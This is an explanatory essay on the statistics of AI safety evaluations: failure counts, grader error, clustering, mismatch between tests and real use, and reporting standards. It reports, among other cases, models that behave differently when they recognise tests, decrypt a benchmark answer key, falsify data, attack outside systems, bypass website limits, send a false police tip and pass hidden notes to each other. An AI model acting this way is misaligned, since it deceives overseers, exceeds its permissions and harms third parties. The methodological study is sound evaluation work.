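Significance tests, likelihood ratios, Bayesian updates and e-values usually assume that every flagged response is a real failure and that the trials are independent and resemble the use the claim covers. If any of these assumptions is wrong, two failures in 1,000 trials may be unsurprising even if the model fails no more than once in 10,000 conversations. The evaluator has to rule out these other explanations before concluding that the model fails more often than claimed.

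### Mistakes by the grader

When failures are rare, even a very accurate grader can produce more false alarms than real failures. Suppose it catches every real failure but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses. If the model fails at exactly the claimed ceiling, 1,000 trials will produce on average 0.1 real failures and one false alarm. The chance of two or more flagged responses is then 30%, compared with 0.47% with no false alarms.

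The table shows the chance of at least two flagged responses in 1,000 trials, for a grader that catches every real failure.

| Harmless responses wrongly flagged | Model fails 1 in 10,000 | Model fails 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47% | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 59% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.95% | 99.98% |

False alarms also make safe and unsafe models harder to tell apart. With a perfect grader, two failures are 41 times as likely at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 as at the ceiling. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses, two flagged responses are only 1.3 times as likely at the higher rate.

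To keep the chance of a wrongful rejection at or below 5%, the grader must wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 3,900 harmless responses. Showing that with 95% confidence would require testing the grader on about 11,700 harmless responses with no false alarms, far more responses than the test itself contains.

If the grader's error rates are known, the evaluator can correct for them with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as graders. In its simplest form, it is

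true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of real failures caught − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the grader catches 90% of real failures and flags two responses in 1,000. The corrected failure rate is about 1 in 900 if the grader's false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, but zero if the false-alarm rate is 2 in 1,000. A tiny error in the assumed false-alarm rate can therefore change the conclusion. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) adds that the error rates should come from a sample drawn the same way as the test. A grader may make more mistakes on some kinds of content, so error rates measured on a convenient set of examples could make the correction wrong.

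Only two responses were flagged, so it is easy to read both. If a careful reader confirms both failures, the P-value is 0.0047 again. If one is harmless, only one failure remains and the P-value is 0.095. Even a reader who wrongly confirms 1 in 20 false alarms reduces the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000, which lowers the chance of wrongly rejecting the claim to about 1%.

Reading only the flagged responses does not reveal failures that the grader missed. Missed failures make it harder to reject a false claim, but they don't make a rejection less trustworthy. If the grader catches only one failure in five, the chance of rejecting the claim for a model that fails once in 1,000 trials falls from 26% to 1.8%.

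Missed failures are a bigger problem for an evaluator who wants to show that a model is safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language model used to check agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. The paper concludes that a reported failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked the responses independently. Even if an evaluator knew that a grader caught exactly one failure in five, 30,000 trials without a flagged response would show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 2,000, rather than 1 in 10,000.

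Asking the same grader again does not replace an independent check. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times. On one set of items, the ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because a model that misjudges an item once tends to misjudge it again.

People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next also counts failures to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers. A developer who counted only harmful answers and an evaluator who also counted gibberish could report very different failure rates from the same transcripts.

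### Failures that come in groups

Suppose both failures in the running example came from slightly different versions of the same request. If the evaluator counts them as one event, the P-value rises from 0.0047 to 0.095, and a 5% test no longer rejects the claim.

Counting the two failures as one event makes sense if the evaluator added the second version because the first had caused a failure. It is too cautious if both versions were in the test from the start. At the ceiling, the average number of failures in 1,000 trials is 0.1, however the trials are related. If more than 5% of such tests had two or more failures, the average would exceed 0.1, so the P-value for two failures cannot be above 0.05. A test at the 5% level would still reject the claim, but one at the 1% level might not.

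Real failures do cluster. *BioTIER* (2026) tests whether models refuse dangerous requests about biology. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 20 requests that it should have refused, and nine of them came from a single theme with only 12 prompts. These nine failures may reflect one gap in the model's training, so they are weaker evidence of how it behaves on other themes than nine unrelated failures would be.

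The usual measure of how much information clustering removes is the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who introduced it in 1965. For groups of equal size, it is approximately

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. ρ is 0 when trials in the same group are no more alike than trials in different groups, and 1 when trials in the same group always give the same result. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

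For example, suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 prompts by making ten versions of each of 100 requests, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, so the 1,000 trials estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 526 independent ones. The design effect is much larger, about 40, in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per underlying rule and an intraclass correlation of about 0.9. Its thousands of questions give an effective sample of about 130.

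The evaluator should not use the effective sample size in the binomial test, because this would make the evidence against the claim look stronger, when clustering should make it weaker. The P-value would fall to 0.0013, the value for two failures in 526 independent trials. The design effect describes how much an estimate varies, but a test of a few failures needs the probability of a particular count.

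Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model when clustering matters. The model gives each group its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, so most groups may almost never fail while a few fail often. With 100 groups of ten, an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and ρ of 0.1, the chance of two or more failures is 2.1%, so a test would still reject the claim at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

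The evaluator needs this model when the test contains several related trials per group and too few failures for a bell-curve approximation. But two failures are also too few to estimate ρ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual corrections also understate the uncertainty when there are few groups, and that earlier trial runs are often too small to estimate ρ well. An evaluator without a good estimate can use the limit of 0.05, which does not depend on ρ.

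Clustering also makes a test with no failures less reassuring, as Salako and Zhao showed in their work on correlated tests. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, it has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 independent trials. If the trials come in groups of ten that always pass or fail together, there are only 3,000 independent chances to fail, and the model has a 74% chance of passing them all.

### What counts as one trial

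The meaning of a failure count can depend on the choice of trial unit. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, for example, reports four flagged prompts out of 328. If each prompt is one trial, the failure rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

But each prompt had five responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, four to 20 responses could have been harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to Kaur's account of the card, the attack worked in about half the responses to one flagged prompt.

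The exact number of harmful responses could determine whether a safety claim is rejected. Suppose the claim was that at most 1 in 500 responses would be harmful. At that rate, we would expect about 3.3 harmful responses in 1,640, so four would be unremarkable, but twenty would be strong evidence against the claim. Even if the five responses to each prompt always agreed, so that the twenty harmful responses counted as only four failures in 328 trials, the P-value would be about 0.005.

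Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave about 225 prompts to four models. With three answers per prompt, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures, and a few pairs produced most of the failures. With up to 100 answers per prompt, some prompts that had seemed safe occasionally caused failures. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after 20 to 50 answers.

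Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times underestimates the risk. This is true for finding which prompts can cause a failure. A prompt that causes a failure 1% of the time has a 97% chance of producing none in three attempts. But three attempts at each of many such prompts would still give an average failure rate of about 1%. For a claim about ordinary use, testing 1,000 different prompts once each is therefore usually better than testing ten prompts 100 times each.

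Answers to the same prompt form a group, so the design effect applies to them as well. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, collected 2,400 responses, with an average of 20 per prompt. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.9 and an effective sample size of 407. More answers to the same 120 or so prompts could not have raised the effective sample size above about 465.

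For agents, a trial could be a single step, a whole task or a long series of attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Evaluators divide the task into milestones, start the agent just before each one, and see whether it gets past it, which the developer hopes never happens.

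Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails ten attempts at each. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at a confidence level of 97.5%. With the same test results, the answer is at least 169 if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

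The difference is large because an agent that loses its progress has to pass all four milestones in a row. If it has a 1% chance at each milestone and makes 100 attempts, its chance of completing the task is about 1 in a million. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes among the 100 attempts, so its chance is 1.8%.

These calculations also assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the *transport assumption* and point out that the test does not check it. Suppose 1% of users know a trick that gets the agent past every milestone. Tests with a new user at each milestone would show a 1% success rate, which suggests a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing two in a row. The true chance would be 1%, because a user who can get the agent past the first milestone can also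 get it past the second.

### Test inputs and real use

Two failures found by deliberate search show that a model can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use, because the search may have concentrated on prompts that real users almost never write.

Such a search can still help distinguish acceptable models from unsafe ones if the evaluator knows how often it finds a failure in each kind. In one of Kaur's illustrative cases, a search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so it is 9 times as likely to find one in an unsafe model. If the search instead finds a failure in 85% of acceptable models, it is only 1.06 times as likely to find one in an unsafe model. Evaluators can estimate these rates only by trying the search on models they already know to be acceptable or unsafe.

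An evaluator who uses a benchmark to estimate a failure rate in real use needs to know how common the tested requests are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. It suggests multiplying the failure rate for each kind of request by the share of real conversations that contain it. For example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests in one benchmark. About 1 in 2,000 requests in a large collection of real conversations were of this kind, so the estimated rate of this failure in ordinary use is about 1 in 90,000.

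That calculation assumes real requests about self-harm are as likely to cause a failure as those in the benchmark. Kaur found that prompts in two widely used benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers write.

The evaluator can allow for a limited mismatch between the test and real use. If no kind of conversation is more than twice as common in the test as in real use, the failure rate in real use must be at least half the rate for the test's mix of conversations. Two failures in 1,000 trials reject any rate below about 1 in 2,800 for that mix, so they would reject any rate below about 1 in 5,600 for real use, which still rules out the claim of "at most 1 in 10,000". If some kinds of conversation could be five times as common in the test, the limit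 would fall to about 1 in 14,000 and the test would no longer reject the claim.

To show that the failure rate is low, a tester must assume that no important kind of conversation is much rarer in the test than in real use. If one kind is missing from the test, the model could fail in every such conversation and still pass. Kaur therefore argues that a test without failures puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless something links the test to real use.

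OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations provides such a link. Williams and colleagues found that it predicted failure rates better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. But on average it did no better than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the previous one. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replayed setting and the real one, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real setting, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even with an error of that size, we would still reject the claim after two failures, with a limit of about 1 in 7,000.

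*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for failures too rare to measure by replaying conversations. The method generates prompts from a precisely defined distribution and searches for increasingly severe responses. It can give a reproducible estimate for that distribution, but an evaluator would still need to show that the prompts resemble what users write.

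### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, even when the prompts match real use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which removing models' awareness of being tested reliably increased misbehaviour.

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 real conversations but recognises 90% of test conversations as tests and never fails in those. Its failure rate in the test would be 1 in 10,000, which is the claimed ceiling. Its failure rate in real use is ten times that, but a test of 1,000 trials would reject the claim only 0.47% of the time, compared with 26% if the model recognised none of the trials as tests.

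Tests can also overestimate how often a model misbehaves in real use, because it might take a harmful action if it thinks nothing real is at stake. This could happen in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines models in simulated computer environments. In a majority of their runs, most of the models considered whether internet services were simulated. They often called the services real in one part of a transcript and simulated in another, so it can be hard to tell what a model believed when it acted.

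One check is to compare how often a model mentions being tested in the evaluation and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did this for a new language model and found similar levels in both, except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compared its tests with records of real coding work at the UK's AI Security Institute. It also asked models directly whether a transcript came from a test, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. It notes that some awareness may be unavoidable, since many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real use.

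*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often. Recognising a test could bias a failure count in either direction. If it only makes a model behave better, two confirmed failures are at least as strong a reason to reject the safety claim as they seem. But if the model failed because it thought the situation was simulated, the failures may be weak evidence of what it would do with real users.

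## What an evaluation report should state

Two failures in 1,000 trials can be strong evidence against a safety claim or almost none, depending on how the evaluator chose the prompts, who graded the answers and when the testing stopped. The evaluator has to report these facts because readers cannot infer them from the failure count. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, argue that a result supports a claim only if the claim, how the study was run and the statistical method's guarantee all match. In their simulation of studies with no real effect, checking the data 100 times raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 37.6%. A reader who saw only the final P-value could not have known about the repeated checks.

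### What each method needs

| Fact | Methods that need it |
|---|---|
| The claimed ceiling and the definition of a failure | All |
| The numbers of failures and trials, in the same unit | All |
| How the evaluator chose the inputs | All |
| How often the grader is wrong, and who checked the failures | All |
| Which trials are related | All |
| How many other claims or categories the evaluator examined | All, though they allow for it in different ways |
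| A rival failure rate | Likelihood ratios, power and e-values |
| The rule for stopping | Significance tests, confidence intervals and power |
| The order of the results | E-values checked during the test |
| Prior probabilities | Bayesian methods |
| The cost of each kind of mistake | Rules for deciding on a release |

The developer has to state the claimed maximum failure rate before the test. Otherwise, after two failures in 1,000 trials, the developer could revise the claim to "at most 1 in 2,000", which a test at the 5% significance level would not reject.

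The evaluator also has to define the failure in advance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes a count very close to the running example. In two of 1,266 web-research tasks, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Against a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, two failures in 1,266 trials have a P-value of 0.007. However, Anthropic said it had never seen this behaviour, so nobody could have set a ceiling for it beforehand. Suppose the people reading the transcripts would have noticed any of 100 surprising behaviours, each with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. If the behaviours are independent, the chance that at least one of them occurs two or more times is 52%. The two cases show that the model can do this, but the P-value is only weak evidence that its failure rate is above 1 in 10,000.

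Mixing units can make the same system look much safer or much more dangerous. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In OpenAI's own tests, the model resisted 99.79% of the time, averaged over single queries. In tests by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts was 8.5%. The two sets of tests used different attacks, but much of the gap comes from measuring single attempts in one and sets of 15 in the other. A failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would become about 3.1% over 15 independent attempts.

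Likelihood ratios do not depend on the stopping rule. Two failures in 1,000 trials favour a rate of 1 in 1,000 over the ceiling by 41 to 1, whether the evaluator planned 1,000 trials or stopped there because the budget ran out. The evaluator should still report the rule, because readers who prefer P-values need it to interpret them. Readers can calculate the likelihood ratio for any rival rate from the numbers of failures and trials. By contrast, a power calculation requires the evaluator to name a rate in advance, and an e-value requires the evaluator to fix each bet before the trial it applies to.

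The plan should also state the rule for deciding what action to take, because different rules can lead to different actions. After one failure in the running example, a 5% significance test would not reject the claim, but weighing the consequences of a mistake could still justify withholding the model. Someone who chose between these rules after seeing the failure could pick the one that led to the decision they wanted.

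### A model paragraph

For the running example, an evaluator could fit the essential facts into one paragraph:

> Before the test, the developer claimed that the model gives a harmful answer in at most 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The evaluator ran 1,000 conversations, a number fixed in advance, using requests drawn at random from the previous month's traffic, with no more than one from any user. A grading model flagged two conversations, and two people confirmed that both contained harmful answers. The requests in those two conversations were unrelated. The same people read 300 of the other conversations and found no missed failures. The observed failure rate is 0.2%, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.72%. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of two or more failures would be 0.47%. The evaluator had planned to reject the claim if this P-value was 5% or lower, and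 therefore rejects it. The developer had agreed to postpone the release in that case. Before the test, the evaluator had named 1 in 1,000 as the unsafe rate to detect. Exactly two failures are 41 times as probable at that rate as at 1 in 10,000, but the test had only a 26% chance of rejecting the claim at that rate. The test does not show how far the true rate is above the claimed maximum.

The check for missed failures is weaker than it may look. If the grader had missed eight failures among the 998 conversations it did not flag, a random sample of 300 would still have about a 6% chance of containing none of them. Missed failures would not weaken the rejection of the claimed rate, but they would matter if the evaluator were trying to show that the model is safe.

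The statement about power matters less after a rejection than it would have after a pass. If there had been no failures, the report would have to state that the test would probably have missed a model that fails ten times as often as claimed.

"The evaluator rejected the claim at the 5% level" is an accurate summary of this test, provided the report explains the level. "Only two failures were seen" leaves out the number of trials, and "only" suggests a good result when the count is 20 times the number expected at the ceiling. "The claim was disproved" overstates the result, since a model at the ceiling would produce two or more failures about once in 214 tests.

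Writing that "the model fails 0.2% of the time" presents the observed rate as the true one, although the upper end of the interval is 30 times the lower end. Yu and colleagues recommend calling such a figure an observed frequency rather than a probability, and found that safety benchmarks typically report single figures without confidence intervals. Writing that "there is a 99.5% chance that the claim is false" confuses the P-value with the probability that the claim is true.

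After a single failure, a report could correctly state that there is "no significant evidence against the claim" at the 5% level, but readers could easily take this as a pass. Also giving the exact 95% interval, from about 0.003% to 0.56%, would show them that the failure rate could be more than 50 times the claimed ceiling.

### Kaur's template

Kaur has drawn up a template with 22 fields for a developer to fill in for each model and each category of harm. Some fields cover the category and the threat it represents, the method of searching for failures, the unit of a trial, the counts, the number of answers per prompt, and the correlation between related trials. Others cover the confidence limits, the smallest effect the test was meant to detect, the power to detect it, and the evidence threshold, with the costs and prior odds behind it. The template also covers how closely the test matches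 real use and whether the result holds when someone rewords the prompts or tries new kinds of attack.

One field is for the strongest claim that the test supports. Kaur's scale for this compares an unsafe failure rate with a rate half as high. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, a developer needs 138 prompts without a failure to double the odds that the model is safe, and 458 to multiply them by ten. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 10,000, the same claims need 13,862 and 46,049 prompts. With fewer prompts, the developer can still report an upper limit on the failure rate. The last field is for whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to rule out. If so, Kaur wants the developer to admit it and name the other evidence they are relying on.

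The template is for tests with no failures, so an evaluator who has observed any failures needs to change it. It includes an upper confidence limit, but the evaluator needs the lower limit to reject a claimed ceiling. Its formula for the likelihood ratio is also correct only if every trial passed. In the running example, which had two failures, that formula would give a ratio of 0.41 for a rate of 1 in 1,000 compared with the ceiling, which supports the developer's claim. The correct ratio is 100 times as high, about 41, which supports the rate of 1 in 1,000 instead.

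For the "observed power" field, the evaluator should calculate power at the unsafe rate named in advance. Calculating it at the observed rate of 1 in 500 would give 59%, but this figure adds no information beyond the failure count.

Kaur also did a preliminary review of nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their models between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in all nine included the exact numbers of failures and trials for a harm that either occurred or did not. None of the documents described how closely the trials were related to one another. The developers could have reported most of the missing information with little effort, because they already had the counts.

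### Fields that are hard to fill in

Some fields in the report require new experiments. Kaur asks how often the search for failures succeeds against models known to be unsafe and against models known to be acceptable. Developers routinely build models with a known dangerous ability, but Kaur found that almost none report how often their tests detect it. The rate for acceptable models is harder to measure because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable.

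Small samples make the rates at which a search finds failures in unsafe and acceptable models uncertain. Suppose a search finds a failure in nine of ten unsafe models and in none of ten acceptable ones. The exact 95% intervals are 55% to 99.7% for the unsafe models and 0% to 31% for the acceptable ones. At the least favourable ends of those intervals, 55% and 31%, the search is only 1.8 times as likely to find a failure in an unsafe model as in an acceptable one. Kaur suggests that an evaluator who cannot estimate the rate for acceptable models should state an upper limit on it. If a search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and at most 20% of acceptable ones, finding a failure multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by at least 4.5.

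The target model may also detect that it is being tested when the reference models did not. The search would then find failures in the target less reliably than it did in the reference models, so finding none would be weaker evidence of safety.

The gap between the test and real use is just as hard to describe. Kaur asks for the distance between the test prompts and each part of the model's expected traffic, but knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. A developer has its own traffic, but even that does not settle how a model's behaviour in a test relates to its behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about how they will be graded. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models with better test scores still tended to behave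 better in real use, so the scores were useful for ranking models but could not be used to determine the real failure rate.

Two failures are too few to estimate the correlation between related trials well, so the evaluator can give only an upper limit or a figure from earlier tests. The prior odds and the seriousness of mistakes are matters of judgement. An evaluator can leave them unspecified and show the results for several values, but whoever decides on the release has to choose a value for each.

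### Failure counts in recent system cards

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, gives several exact counts of the kind Kaur rarely found. The largest test replayed 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI reports that a monitoring model flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, compared with 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each flag was equally likely to fall on either model, the chance of a split this uneven would be about 1 in 4,000. The exact 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's flag rate is about 0.04% to 0.09%, if the tasks were independent.

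The card also reports most of what a reader needs to interpret those flags. OpenAI used only tasks that it could reconstruct and that involved at least one tool call. It kept the earlier conversation fixed and had each model produce a new final turn, so a trial was one turn, not a whole task. Another model simulated the tools' responses. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

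The monitor's flags can be wrong. OpenAI says the monitor's highest severity level has only been triggered by mistake or in artificial tests. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 in 5,000 harmless turns at the second-highest level, about 11 of the 34 flags would be false alarms. These errors would matter a great deal for a claim that GPT-6 Astra's failure rate is below some ceiling, but less for comparing the two models, because the monitor would make similar mistakes on both.

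Outside testers contributed smaller counts to the same card. The UK's AI Security Institute gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 samples when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly (an exact 95% interval of about 0.05% to 1.4%), and in 60 of 499 when they did not mention internet access. Changing the instructions made a 30-fold difference, so the count of two would mean little without knowing which instructions the model received. The Institute added that the model often considered whether the environment was simulated, and that it was not yet clear how much this influenced its actions.

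Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. It did so in none of the 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm false data would do. The second result puts an upper limit of about 1 in 6,700 on the failure rate, but only for that task with those instructions. Apollo had three days for its tests, and in over 40% of samples the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

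Other results in the card are harder to use. A table of unintended outcomes in simulated office work gives percentages to one decimal place, without counts, and several entries for GPT-6 Astra are 0.0%. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would also appear as 0.0%. Even if these entries mean no failures, readers need the number of trials to judge how strong the evidence is. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

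Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 has a similar problem with rounding. Anthropic writes that attempts to get round restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". That would be true of one case in 20,000 completions and of 900 cases in 10 million. With one case in 20,000, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 0.024%, so the data would not establish that the true rate is below 0.01%. The larger sample would establish this if the monitor caught every case and the completions were independent.

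OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI explains that the alignment tests in the GPT-6.2 cards use environments designed to bring out known kinds of misbehaviour, so the tests' failure counts do not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

### Incidents without a total

Developers now also publish accounts of individual failures. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real forms, exploited a flaw in a university's server and used access tokens to reach data that normally costs money. To test a claimed rate with these cases, a reader would need to know how many runs Anthropic searched and in how many of them the model had access to live websites.

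The number of failures can also be unclear. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page. These submissions could count as one failure or several. The count can also grow after publication, so a report should give the date of the search for failures. For example, the same model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, so a count made in August would have missed it.

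A large total can mislead if most trials gave the model no opportunity to fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers Anthropic's wider search for models that had reached the open internet during tests. Dividing four by 481 million gives a rate of about 1 in 120 million. Anthropic's earlier search, which found three incidents in about 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts, gives 1 in 47,000. Neither figure measures how often a model attacks outside systems when it gets the chance. All four cases came from tests built by one outside partner, in which a mistake had connected the models to the internet, so the relevant total is the number of runs with that mistake. The four cases also cover more than four runs, since Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate runs.

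When OpenAI published six incidents under a new reporting scheme, it warned that they are individual cases and do not measure how often the behaviour occurs, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report. In one incident, models in separate training runs had used an internal file system to pass notes to one another. OpenAI pointed out that this can undermine the assumption that test examples are independent. An evaluator who runs many agents at once should therefore state whether they could communicate.

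### Standards for reporting

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi note that laws and voluntary commitments increasingly require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, but a duty to test does not ensure that the test is large enough to support the claim. Kaur assessed Anthropic's safety policy and the evaluation programmes of the UK's AI Security Institute and the independent evaluator METR against three requirements: enough trials, inputs that match real use, and results that hold beyond the particular prompts tested. The policy and both programmes addressed the last requirement more than the other two, which Kaur blames on a lack of field-wide standards.

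Medical researchers follow the SPIRIT guidelines when they write the plan of a clinical trial and the CONSORT guidelines when they report its results. Kaur wants AI developers to register their plans publicly as well, including the categories of harm, the failure rates they aim to detect and the decision rule.

There is some evidence that fixing the plan in advance changes what researchers report. Patra and Jha cite a comparison of ordinary psychology articles with Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the plan, before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of the gap may be because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many negative results otherwise go unpublished or get reworked. A developer preparing to release a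 model has at least as strong a reason as these researchers to prefer favorable results.

### Whether longer reports help

Longer statistical reports could leave readers less informed. With 50 categories of harm, Kaur's template would have 1,100 entries for each model, and few people deciding whether to release a model would read them all. Those who did might misunderstand them. Patra and Jha find that P-values are still widely misread after a decade of new guidance, and that practice has changed much less than the guidance.

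Precise figures can also make a weak test look strong. An upper limit of 1 in 6,700 is less reassuring than it sounds if it comes from 20,000 runs of one simulated task. Stated confidence levels can be too high even in medicine, where reporting rules are strict. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 randomised trials, which estimated that, for the results most often reported as significant, intervals labelled "95%" contain the true effect only about 90% of the time.

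A report with many statistics gives a developer more choice about which to publicize. If a model with a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 fails once in 1,000 trials, the developer could accurately say that the result was "not statistically significant", and a critic could accurately say that the model failed at ten times the claimed rate. Stating one decision rule in advance limits this, because readers can see which statistic was meant to decide the result.

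The main text of a report can be short, but it should still include the basic facts. Readers can calculate the P-value, the exact interval and the likelihood ratio for any rival rate from the number of failures, the number of trials and the claimed maximum failure rate. They can't work out how the evaluator chose the prompts, when they planned to stop, or whether a person confirmed the failures. If space is short, an evaluator should therefore cut the calculated figures before the facts about how they ran the test.

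Publishing the numbers behind an estimate also lets readers catch mistakes. In their table of estimated failure rates in ordinary use, Yu and colleagues list violence and extremism with a benchmark failure rate of 19.4% and a 0.79% share of real requests. Multiplying these gives about 0.15%, but the table shows 1.15%, which is more than seven times too high.

An evaluator can serve both kinds of reader with a paragraph like the one above and a data file with one row per trial. Each row would give the trial's position in the sequence, the group of related prompts it belongs to, the grader's verdict and the verdict of anyone who checked it. The file can omit the prompts themselves, which matters when they concern weapons. Other people could use the file to recount the failures under a stricter definition, test for clusters or continue the evaluation with an e-value.
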